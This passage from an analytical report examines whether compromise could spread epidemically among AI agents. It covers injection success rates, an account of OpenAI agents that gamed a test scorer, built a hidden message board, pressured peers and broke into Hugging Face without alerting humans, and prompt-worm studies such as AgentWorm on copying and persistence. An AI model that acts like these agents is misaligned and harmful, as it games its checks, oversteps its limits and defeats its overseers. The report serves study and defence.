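Outside tests also show large improvements, though results vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, hosted the contest that OpenAI copied on its platform in late 2025. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and had to make each agent do something harmful without the final reply revealing it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers often can't, but they had only one message in which to succeed.

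According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026 with new scenarios and newer models, so figures from different rounds are not directly comparable. The developers' own reports are even harder to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for both single and repeated attempts across several kinds of task, OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published nothing on prompt injection.

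The table gives more recent results for attackers allowed several attempts. Schneier quotes the first four from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, which used a Gray Swan benchmark. The Gemini and Nemotron figures come from Gray Swan's public tracker, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The last two come from *Climbing the Hill* (2026), whose researchers trained their own attacker.

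| Test | Model attacked | Attempts | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's report | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's report | Muse Spark | 15 | 16.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's report | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's report | GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 | 43.9% |
| Gray Swan tracker | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 2.3% |
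| Gray Swan tracker | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 | 94.3% |
| Attacker trained on a related model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 7.3% |
| Attacker trained on the same model | GPT-5.6 Terra | 10 | 45.0% |

The best models now resist most of these attacks, but their failure rates depend on the test, and so does their ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 0.05 percent of the time against GPT-Red and 3.1 percent of the time on a single attempt in the Gray Swan benchmark. Luna was the most robust GPT-5.6 model in OpenAI's tests of hidden injections but the least robust in Gray Swan's.

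The worst results in the tracker belong to models with public weights. Nvidia's Nemotron is one, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a figure of 64.7 percent for another, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers of these models also have the least power to update every copy. A mixed population may therefore include some agents that are very hard to subvert and others that are easy to subvert and slow to repair.

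Added protections can also help. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded 3.7 percent of the time without them. After Anthropic added a filter for incoming text and a check on dangerous actions, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. This is again the developer's own test.

Willison describes a public challenge in which people made 6,000 failed attempts to extract secrets from an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts had been independent and equally good, the result would put the true success rate below about 0.05 percent with 95 percent confidence, but they were probably neither. Willison still advises against using such an agent where one successful injection could do irreversible damage. His advice is compatible with the optimistic view of outbreaks, because a population of agents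 can resist epidemics even if its members are not safe enough to trust with a bank account.

### Attackers who adapt

Low failure rates have misled researchers before. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. One model trained to resist injections let through 2 percent of a standard set of attacks but 96 percent of the adapted ones. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had no obvious reason to make defences look bad.

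This is strong evidence against trusting any figure from a fixed list of known attacks, but weaker evidence against GPT-Red, because the trained models that Nasr and colleagues broke had learned from attacks that were weak or prepared in advance. They note that in earlier work on image recognition, the training that produced meaningful robustness kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI's self-play does this too. But the image models became robust only to the kinds of attack explored in training, and nobody can list in advance all the ways to mislead a model in ordinary language.

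*Climbing the Hill* comes closer to a direct test. Its attacker at first succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra within ten attempts 6.1 percent of the time, which rose to 45 percent after further training against Terra. The same attacker succeeded 7.3 percent of the time against Sol, and the researchers could not afford to train it on Sol because queries to that model cost much more. OpenAI's advantage in computing power was therefore an obstacle for this team, but it might not be for a government, a rich criminal group or an adversarial agent with access to a lot of computing power.

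Attackers can also adapt within a conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7 percent of the time with one message and 24.7 percent with several. Cisco sells security products, and many of its attacks seem closer to jailbreaks than injections. But agents that work together exchange many messages, so single-message tests probably understate the risk from another agent that keeps trying.

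Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher whom Nolan interviewed, raises the more basic objection that red-teaming catches obvious failures but doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that nobody has set clear limits on what these agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. He is right that training leaves the flaw in place. But an outbreak depends on how often the flaw can be exploited, and training has reduced that considerably.

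### When attempts are cheap

A low failure rate gives less protection than it seems to when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63 percent of the time.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38 percent within ten and 99 percent within a hundred. The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much harder than others, and an attack that has failed many times in a hard one will probably fail again. Assuming independence can also underestimate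 attackers' success, since they learn from their failures. In the Gray Swan contest, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Copies of one model don't fail independently, which can help the attacker. An average success rate of 1 percent could mean that every attack works on one copy in a hundred, or that one attack in a hundred works on almost every copy. In the second case, an attacker who finds that attack can discard the other 99. Dziemian and colleagues found something closer to the second case. When they reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, although fewer than one attempt in fifty had worked on any Claude model in the contest.

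This difference can decide whether an infection is forecast to die out or spread. With a recovery rate of 0.1 per round, Claude Opus 4.5's average attack success rate of 0.5 percent would give a reproduction number of 0.025 in the Agent Smith equation, while a selected attack that worked half the time would give 2.5. An infectious attack would probably succeed less often than that, because it has to work in a different context each time and also make the agent pass it on. But some attacks do work across contexts, and one group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models.

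The cost of finding such an attack is therefore more informative than the average failure rate. For jailbreaks, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found no universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. That cost might deter someone attacking a single agent, but it comes to only 1.4 cents per agent if the attack is used on a million.

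## The view that agents will be recruited rather than infected

The third view is that many agents will join an unsanctioned effort even if no adversary finds an input that defeats their training, which the first two views assume is necessary. An agent may join because the effort serves a goal it already has, because other agents ask it to, or because it runs on the same model as the agents already involved and so reaches the same conclusion in the same situation.

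The code reviewer's company might rate it by how many changes it clears in a day. Another agent could then tell it, truthfully, that several reviewers have started skipping tests for small changes, and invite it to do the same. The message claims no false authority and contains no hidden command, so a filter would miss it. If the reviewer agrees, it does so to raise its rating. A model that resists 99.9 percent of injections could still accept this invitation.

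Most of the evidence comes from one incident. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of why the agents joined. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem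 before it acts.

Neither account argues that recruitment will matter more than infection in general. The case for that view is an interpretation of what they report.

### How isolated agents found a shared channel

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security exercises. In each exercise, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these exercises, each in its own closed environment. Some had budgets large enough to work for days.

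Many of the agents had an exercise that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. Of the exercises, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents later discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat.

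The environments were separate, but all fetched software from the same internal repository, where users could see each other's activity. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible exercise realised that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folder names. It created a folder and used the name to ask for help. Other agents found the folder and immediately worked out how to post their own messages. One wrote in its chain of thought: "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board."

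Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The number of agents posting did not grow as an infection would have. It rose by less than half between the third hour and the sixth, and the later increases came when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. New agents generally found the board on their own while searching the repository, so they did not need contact with an agent that already used it. This resembles an outbreak with a common source, such as a contaminated well, more than a disease that passes from person to person. The reproduction number is a poor guide to such an outbreak, because resetting one agent after another leaves the source in place.

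### From cheating on a test to attacking a company

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag and disqualify them for cheating. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it.

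About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived that had the same exercise as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings, and the newcomer took over as an organiser. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

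Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs, which could reveal more about the scorer. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and another agent confirmed it worked. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 to over 90 percent. By that afternoon, roughly 60 percent of the board's traffic was about Hugging Face.

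The sequence of events suggests that visible success drew in more agents than any request did. Credentials had been available for most of a day, and agents had been asking one another for help with Hugging Face since 9 July, but hundreds switched to the attack only once they could see it was making progress.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. The investigators think an outside process probably ended their runs, but they could not establish what it was. All eleven agents they had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The loss of the coordinators may not have caused this decline, because many ordinary participants disappeared with them and the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer.

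OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. According to OpenAI, none of this work improved the agents' scores.

### What the agents wanted

About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the board took part in the attack at some point. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

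Wijk and colleagues had an AI read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and record every reason each one gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the exercise, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
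| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Agents gave between three and four reasons on average, and nearly all gave one about passing the test. Only a quarter mentioned an assignment, and about a fifth mentioned helping others. This favours the simplest version of the recruitment view, in which agents join because the effort serves a goal they already have, and most of these agents seem to have needed an opportunity more than persuasion.

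The table may still understate the influence of other agents. A chain of thought usually records what an agent hopes to gain, but may leave out why it accepted a plan it would normally reject. One agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The table might count this agent as seeking information about the scorer, although its peers' example had helped it set aside its objection.

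Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help them, but hoped to find something interesting and share it. The investigators think agents knew the activity was unethical and outside their task, and joined because they thought the group's research would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their peers. The agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own exercises, and the investigators saw no sign of agents using others' work without contributing. Explicit trades, in which one agent helped another in return for the same favour, were rare.

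OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions to copy. In the review of 100 joiners, the AI judged that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues add that these motives were often hard to tell apart. The disagreement barely affects the recruitment view, because an agent with either motive was trying to pass its test.

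### Recruiters and reluctant agents

Some agents on the board recruited others, though not for the attack on Hugging Face. The main organiser told long-running agents to find others that had nearly used up their budgets and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. The results would help everyone else. These exchanges are the clearest examples of one agent pressuring another.

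In one case, an agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent asked it to honour its commitment, arguing that the reluctant agent had nothing to lose because it had already seen the flag by illegitimate means and would fail anyway, and that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent reasoned that its instinct was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It appears to have gone ahead, though the investigators could not confirm this.

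Another agent still had a very large budget and worried that ending its run early would be a bad trade. After other agents told it to sacrifice itself now, it reasoned that "our own utility maybe already near zero" and concluded that sacrifice was rational.

Both agents gave in to an argument with a false premise. The check they feared did not exist, so they could still have passed by submitting the flag. The agents urging them seem to have believed the premise too, so this was not deception in the sense that Smith and colleagues use. A group of agents can apparently persuade its members to make serious sacrifices because of a mistake they all share.

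A third case is harder to classify. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission: "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" This looks more like prompt injection than persuasion, since the agent deferred to a message from a source with no authority to give orders. But nobody had crafted the message to exploit a weakness in the model, and a filter that blocked the word "go" would be useless. One researcher pointed out to Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain settings, which could explain why they accepted one another's orders. The investigators could not pursue this because it fell outside their scope.

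Some agents resisted. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another realised that its stolen access would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using other stolen credentials. OpenAI also quotes agents that declined to take part, and reports that some agents acted to stop the transfer of private data. Neither account gives a refusal rate, though Wijk and colleagues say that ethical concerns rarely materially changed what agents did.

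Peer influence could also restrain an agent. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but suspected that this would be social engineering and asked the board to approve or veto it. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first obeyed. Both were working from a system that agents had broken into, and the agent that vetoed the email had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers.

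No agent alerted a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one. Some instead raised their concerns on the board, as if it were the proper authority. This is a poor sign for groups of agents that monitor one another, because a defender that declines to join but reports nothing leaves its principals unaware of the problem.

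### Signed messages

Anyone could post to the board under any name. On 13 July, an agent accidentally used another's name and triggered an unwanted action. To guard against deliberate impersonation, other agents began signing their messages cryptographically. Each published a public key, a number that others could use to check its signatures, and kept the matching private key secret. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages between them. A later wave of agents found the board and adopted the same method.

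A signature proved only that a message came from whoever had published the key, not that the agent had an honest claim to its name or that its orders were sensible. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The scheme could also have made the group harder to break up from outside. Proof of identity is usually a tool for defenders, but here it mostly helped the agents that defenders would have wanted to stop. If OpenAI had discovered the board at that point and posted false orders to stand down, agents that insisted on signatures from known colleagues would have ignored them.

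### Copies that reason alike

The most distinctive argument for the recruitment view is that many agents are copies of one model. If one copy decides, on reflection, that joining a group effort is a good idea, other copies in the same situation will probably decide the same, because the same training shaped their judgement. Each agent then needs only a cue to join, such as discovering that others are present, and no agent has to send another a message that compromises it.

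The history of the board supports this. Agents in training had been leaving notes for one another in the same repository since 12 May. In early July, heavy traffic from agents knocked the repository out of service, and on 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased every message. OpenAI's timeline lists the rebuild under 8 July. The erasure was a side effect of security repairs, and the leaders handling the response did not yet understand what the agents had been doing with the repository.

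By late 8 July, agents had built two new boards about five hours apart. The founder of the second, which became the main one, did not know about the first. Everything the agents had written before was gone, so it could not have guided them.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI notes that the research model behind the new board had been in training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI normally trains its models to work with other agents through an approved tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool improvised their own channels, and training then reinforced this behaviour. During one training run, unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this made the agents more likely to come up with the idea of a message board in July.

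The habit therefore persisted in the model's weights, as a backdoor does, but nobody had planted it and it had no secret trigger for a defender to search for.

Wijk and colleagues found other signs that the agents thought alike. Two agents separately invented the same system of personal mailboxes within about five hours. Agents also immediately understood one another's clipped messages, even when they seemed to contain too little information to make sense. Wijk and colleagues suggest that instances of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks, may share enough context to understand what the messages leave out.

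Still, similar agents may act alike because they are in the same situation, rather than because they are similar. Nearly every agent on the board had an exercise it could not solve, believed the same false story about the scorer and read the same messages. A varied group of models might have behaved much the same way. Copies of one model also disagreed. They vetoed one another's plans, ignored requests to wait and overwrote one another's work, and a few refused to take part. The differences in their contexts were evidently enough to lead them to different decisions.

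A fairer test would give models from several companies the same impossible exercises and compare how often they join. The incident involved only two models, both from OpenAI, so we cannot tell how much of the behavior came from their shared training and how much from their shared circumstances. Wijk and colleagues do mention reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, which suggests that the tendency is not limited to one model.

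### Why 90 percent is not a recruitment rate

The 90 percent figure shows how readily agents that already cheat together will take a further step. It doesn't show that nine in ten agents in general would join an attack if their peers were doing it. The 533 agents behind the figure had searched a system they were meant to use only for installing software, found the board, which was an unauthorised channel, and stayed on it for hours, mostly in the company of agents that were trying to cheat. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the board, which is 6 percent or less if the total was at least 20,000. Nobody tried to recruit the agents that never found the board, so how they would have responded is unknown.

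The conditions were unusual in other ways. Agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the board, and OpenAI had given some of them far more than its customers can buy. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. Its usual monitors were not running on these tests.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions that customers get. If that holds up, ordinary instructions to stay within bounds would prevent most such behaviour. But OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not say whether the models had hundreds of peers urging them on, and an agent that behaves well alone may not do so under that pressure.

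The incident also weakens the idea that recruitment would be invisible. A filter that searched messages for known attacks might have found nothing in the founder's request for help, but the agents openly discussed what they were doing in their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tried hard to fool automated checks and only rarely reasoned about hiding from people. OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This judgement was made in hindsight, and it depends on agents continuing to reason openly.

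The evidence is limited because the transcripts were often millions of tokens long, and Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators had no time to check in detail how motives were classified. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal window as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their data came from the last week. The account of how the habit arose in training therefore comes only from OpenAI.

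### Whether these agents were defenders to begin with

A more basic objection is that these agents were already trying to cheat before they met, so nobody had to persuade them. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and whose training had sometimes rewarded cheating. Their behavior is therefore little evidence of how often aligned agents could be recruited.

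The objection holds for most of the attackers. The incident is good evidence that misaligned agents can find one another and cooperate on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that they can win over an agent loyal to its principals.

One reply is that the remaining 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Sol resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections, so resistance to injection evidently does not guarantee resistance to recruitment. But Sol may also have been harder to recruit than the prototype. Investigators searched for agents that had used the board and collected 1,196 transcripts, 122 of them from Sol. If 5 percent of 700 attackers were Sol agents, about 35 of the 122 joined, or 29 percent, compared with about 62 percent for the prototype. These are rough figures, and the Sol agents may have had smaller budgets or run at different times. Still,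 the figures suggest that the choice of model matters a good deal, even with most safeguards off.

Some agents, including the one that received the "GO", also began with the right objection but dropped it under the influence of others, which is closer to winning over a guard. OpenAI presents the case as an example and does not say how common such reversals were.

Agents that monitor other agents may come to sympathise with them. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts in their investigation, a job much like a monitor's, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about without questioning it. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and Sol failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no specific instance of Sol lying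 to them, but they could not rule it out, and they worried that reading about agents that colluded might make collusion more likely. Such sympathy falls far short of joining an attack, but Sol showed it with no impossible exercise to pass and nothing to gain, and the agents it was reading about were not trying to win it over.

Measuring how much the peers mattered would require giving the same impossible exercises to agents with and without a board. If isolated agents attacked outside companies about as often, the board would have added skill and labor but little motive. Neither account reports such a comparison. Controlled experiments in which one model tries to persuade another to do something harmful come closer to isolating the effect of persuasion, because the experimenter sets the target's initial goals.

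If a shared goal was the main reason the agents joined in, the natural remedy is to remove that goal. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and training them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. An agent willing to report that its exercise was impossible would have had little reason to look for a board.

Cotra's own conclusion is darker than the joint report's. Her impression is that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She worries that a future group of agents could secretly establish itself inside an AI company, recruit newer and more capable models, and try to make them loyal to the group. The founder's handover to its better-funded successor is a small precedent for passing on such a project. But those two agents had the same exercise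 and the same goal, so the founder did not have to win its successor over. A newer model with different training might not share the group's goals.

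## Do self-replicating prompts work on current agents?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face found one another through a shared repository and chose to join. A prompt worm, by contrast, has to spread through its text. An agent must obey the text and copy it into something it sends or saves, and another agent must then read that copy. People disagree about how often all three steps happen with current models, and researchers have measured part of this.

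### Three conditions for spread

Suppose a compromised agent copies the prompt into its output 40 percent of the time. Three other agents read each copy, and each of them obeys it 50 percent of the time. The compromised agent then compromises 0.4 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.6 others on average, which is the reproduction number. The figures are multiplied because the prompt spreads only if an agent copies it and another agent reads and obeys the copy. Ten compromised agents would compromise six more, those six would compromise about four, and the outbreak would end after about 15 new cases. With six readers per copy instead of three, the reproduction number would be 1.2 and the outbreak would grow.

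Multiplying the rates of obeying and copying works only if researchers measure copying among the agents that obeyed. Suppose half the agents run on a model that always obeys and copies the prompt, and the other half on a model that never does either. Obeying and copying each average 50 percent, which multiplies to 25 percent, but half the agents do both.

Developers mostly publish only how often agents obey an injection, not how often they copy it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives a success rate of about 3.8 percent for stronger injections against GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, if copying succeeds 40 percent of the time, a compromised agent would need about 66 other agents to read its output for the outbreak to grow. Few agents write to that many others before someone restores them, though one that edits a company-wide file might. An attacker with an unusually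 effective injection would need far fewer readers.

### From email assistants to working agents

Researchers at Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit built the first well-known prompt worm, Morris II, in 2024. They named it after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. In their abstract, they describe it as the first worm designed for systems of connected AI applications (reproduced in Schneier, 2024, *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*).

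Its targets were email assistants that search stored messages for relevant material before they write a reply. When an assistant retrieved a stored malicious email, the underlying model (GPT-4 or Gemini Pro) followed the prompt inside it and put personal data from other emails into the reply. Schneier describes how the reply also carried the prompt into the recipient's store, where another assistant could retrieve it. According to Elgan, in *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems*, the researchers also tested LLaVA, the model family behind Agent Smith. Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* applied the same idea to teams of agents that pass messages to one another.

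*AgentWorm* points out two limits of Morris II. Its assistants were simplified ones built for the experiment, and the worm controlled only the reply an assistant was writing, so it stopped once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email. Agents in 2026 have standing instructions they can edit, scheduled tasks and access to a terminal, all of which give a worm more to exploit. But their models have also had much more training against prompt injection.

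### How often agents obey and copy

The largest measurement comes from AgentWorm, which attacked OpenClaw. OpenClaw is free software that runs an AI agent on the user's own machine and connects it to messaging services. Its telemetry showed more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. The researchers, most of them at Peking University, ran an unmodified version of OpenClaw on an isolated network.

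An infected agent tried to infect a healthy one by sharing a link to a web page, recommending an add-on package (a "skill") from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or sending the worm's text directly in a message. It could make up to three attempts, each lasting up to eight conversation turns. The researchers counted an attack as a success only if the target saved the worm in its standing instructions, carried out the attacker's command after a restart, and then included the worm in its answer to an ordinary message.

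The attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials, with 50 for each combination of five models, three routes and three kinds of harmful command.

| Model | Web page | Skill package | Direct message | All routes | Passed the worm on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 64% |
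| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 55% |

The last column matters most for an outbreak, and it is higher than the overall success rate for every model. Some agents refused to run the harmful command but still passed the worm to others. The researchers call these agents "asymptomatic carriers", and an operator who looked only for harmful actions would miss them. Kimi-K2.5 ran the command in 48 percent of trials and passed the worm on in 55 percent.

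The skill packages worked best, apparently because the agents trusted a package's set-up instructions more than a stranger's message. GLM-5 resisted about 60 percent of attacks through the other two routes but only one in ten through packages.

Repeated attempts also made the worm much more successful. On the first attempt, it succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 in 22 percent of trials and against DeepSeek-V3.2 in 54 percent. By the third attempt, those figures had risen to 40 and 78 percent. The researchers attribute most of DeepSeek's increase to chance variation in the model's answers, since even repeating the attempt unchanged helped.

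These models were widely used in early 2026, and four ranked among the ten most popular for OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. But none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose best models resist injection far better in most tests, so the 63 percent figure is weak evidence about agents that run on those. It may still be a fair guide to cheaper models. The newer Nemotron and Kimi models in Gray Swan's tracker also failed most of the time, though on a different test.

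### OpenAI's models copy injections too

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Self-replicating prompt injections exist* that some of its models would reproduce an injection. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to 27 June, 90 days earlier.

OpenAI had asked for this behaviour. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese report that quotes the post at length, researchers gave an attacker in the style of GPT-Red its usual goals and also required the injection to make the target repeat it somewhere other people or agents could read it. The finding therefore shows what an attacker can produce when it searches for a worm, and nobody saw one arise by itself.

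The search succeeded with emails, files, code comments and Slack messages. In the simplest case, a user asked an agent to answer an email, and the agent's reply reproduced the email, including its hidden instruction. Email programs already do something similar, which may help explain why the agent complied. In other cases, the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file, or removed a security scan from a program's build script. The tools were simulated, so no real files or emails were involved.

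The email and file cases used internal versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack case used GPT-5.5. Both models were recent but predate the improvement OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red breaks nearly every model it attacks up to and including GPT-5.5, so success against these targets is unsurprising. OpenAI is now adding self-replication to the goals it trains future models to resist. Neither Cross nor CBINEWS gives a success rate or a result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

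OpenAI demonstrated one copying step each time. CBINEWS describes the Slack case as "multi-hop", but a single agent followed a chain of messages, each leading to the next, and then reposted the injection. Cross notes that no second agent picked up the copy in the published examples. The experiment therefore shows that the first two conditions hold for some OpenAI models but does not test the third.

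OpenAI described the attack as new, although Morris II preceded it by two years and AgentWorm had already infected agents one after another. The apparently new finding is that an automated attacker, when told to look for such prompts, could find ones that worked on a leading company's models. This weakens the optimistic argument that a prompt that does two jobs at once would be too hard to write.

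### Chains of infected agents

AgentWorm measured how far an infection travelled from one agent to the next. The researchers started 30 chains by each of three routes and stopped counting after five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skill packages, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. The chance of success at each hop was 96, 86 and 74 percent, respectively.

These figures are consistent if the chance of success per hop is the number of successful hops divided by the number attempted. In that case, about four in five package chains and a third of web chains were still going when the test stopped, while almost every direct-message chain had broken.

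The difference comes from how the attack is copied. A package or web page stays the same however many agents recommend it, and an infected agent only has to pass on a pointer to it. A direct message has to go through the model, which rewrites it a little each time. As the text spread, the researchers saw an order from a coordinator turn into a suggestion from a colleague, and the instructions became vaguer. Hammond and colleagues' news-rewriting experiment suggested this kind of decay. Attacks that rely on a web page or package also give defenders an opening, because removing that page or package would stop every copy that points to it.

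Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tried to overcome the decay. They had one model write candidate prompts, a second summarise and paraphrase them as agents do in practice, and a third judge what survived. The selected prompts kept more of their ability to persist and spread than ordinary ones, though heavy compression still damaged the exact wording. Zha and Wang give no figures for this because they withheld details while the makers of the affected software prepared fixes. Rewriting probably slows a worm less if its maker has planned for it.

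Their worm infected three agents in a row on each of three open-source agent frameworks, which they call A, B and C, with no human action needed after the first message. Compliance was 100 percent on both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they don't state the number of trials beside that figure, so it could come from a handful of runs. The result is better evidence about the software around the models than about the models themselves, both for that reason and because the two models were well behind the leading ones by 2026.

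A worm could keep spreading even if a single chain of infections breaks after three hops, because a real agent could pass it to several others. At 74 percent per hop and two new contacts per agent, each infected agent would infect about 1.5 others on average (the reproduction number). The outbreak would stop if the success rate kept falling with each rewriting, but the published average doesn't show whether the fifth hop was much harder than the first.

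### What persistence adds

A worm that stays in an agent's memory can reach more readers. In the earlier example, the prompt reached three readers and had a reproduction number of 0.6. If it survives for five sessions and reaches three new readers in each, it reaches 15 in total, and its reproduction number rises to 3 even though the prompt is no more convincing.

AgentWorm tested whether the worm survived restarts in 90 further trials, restarting each infected agent five times. The worm was still in the standing instructions every time, and no agent noticed and removed it. Agents carried out the harmful command after 78 to 90 percent of restarts, depending on the route.

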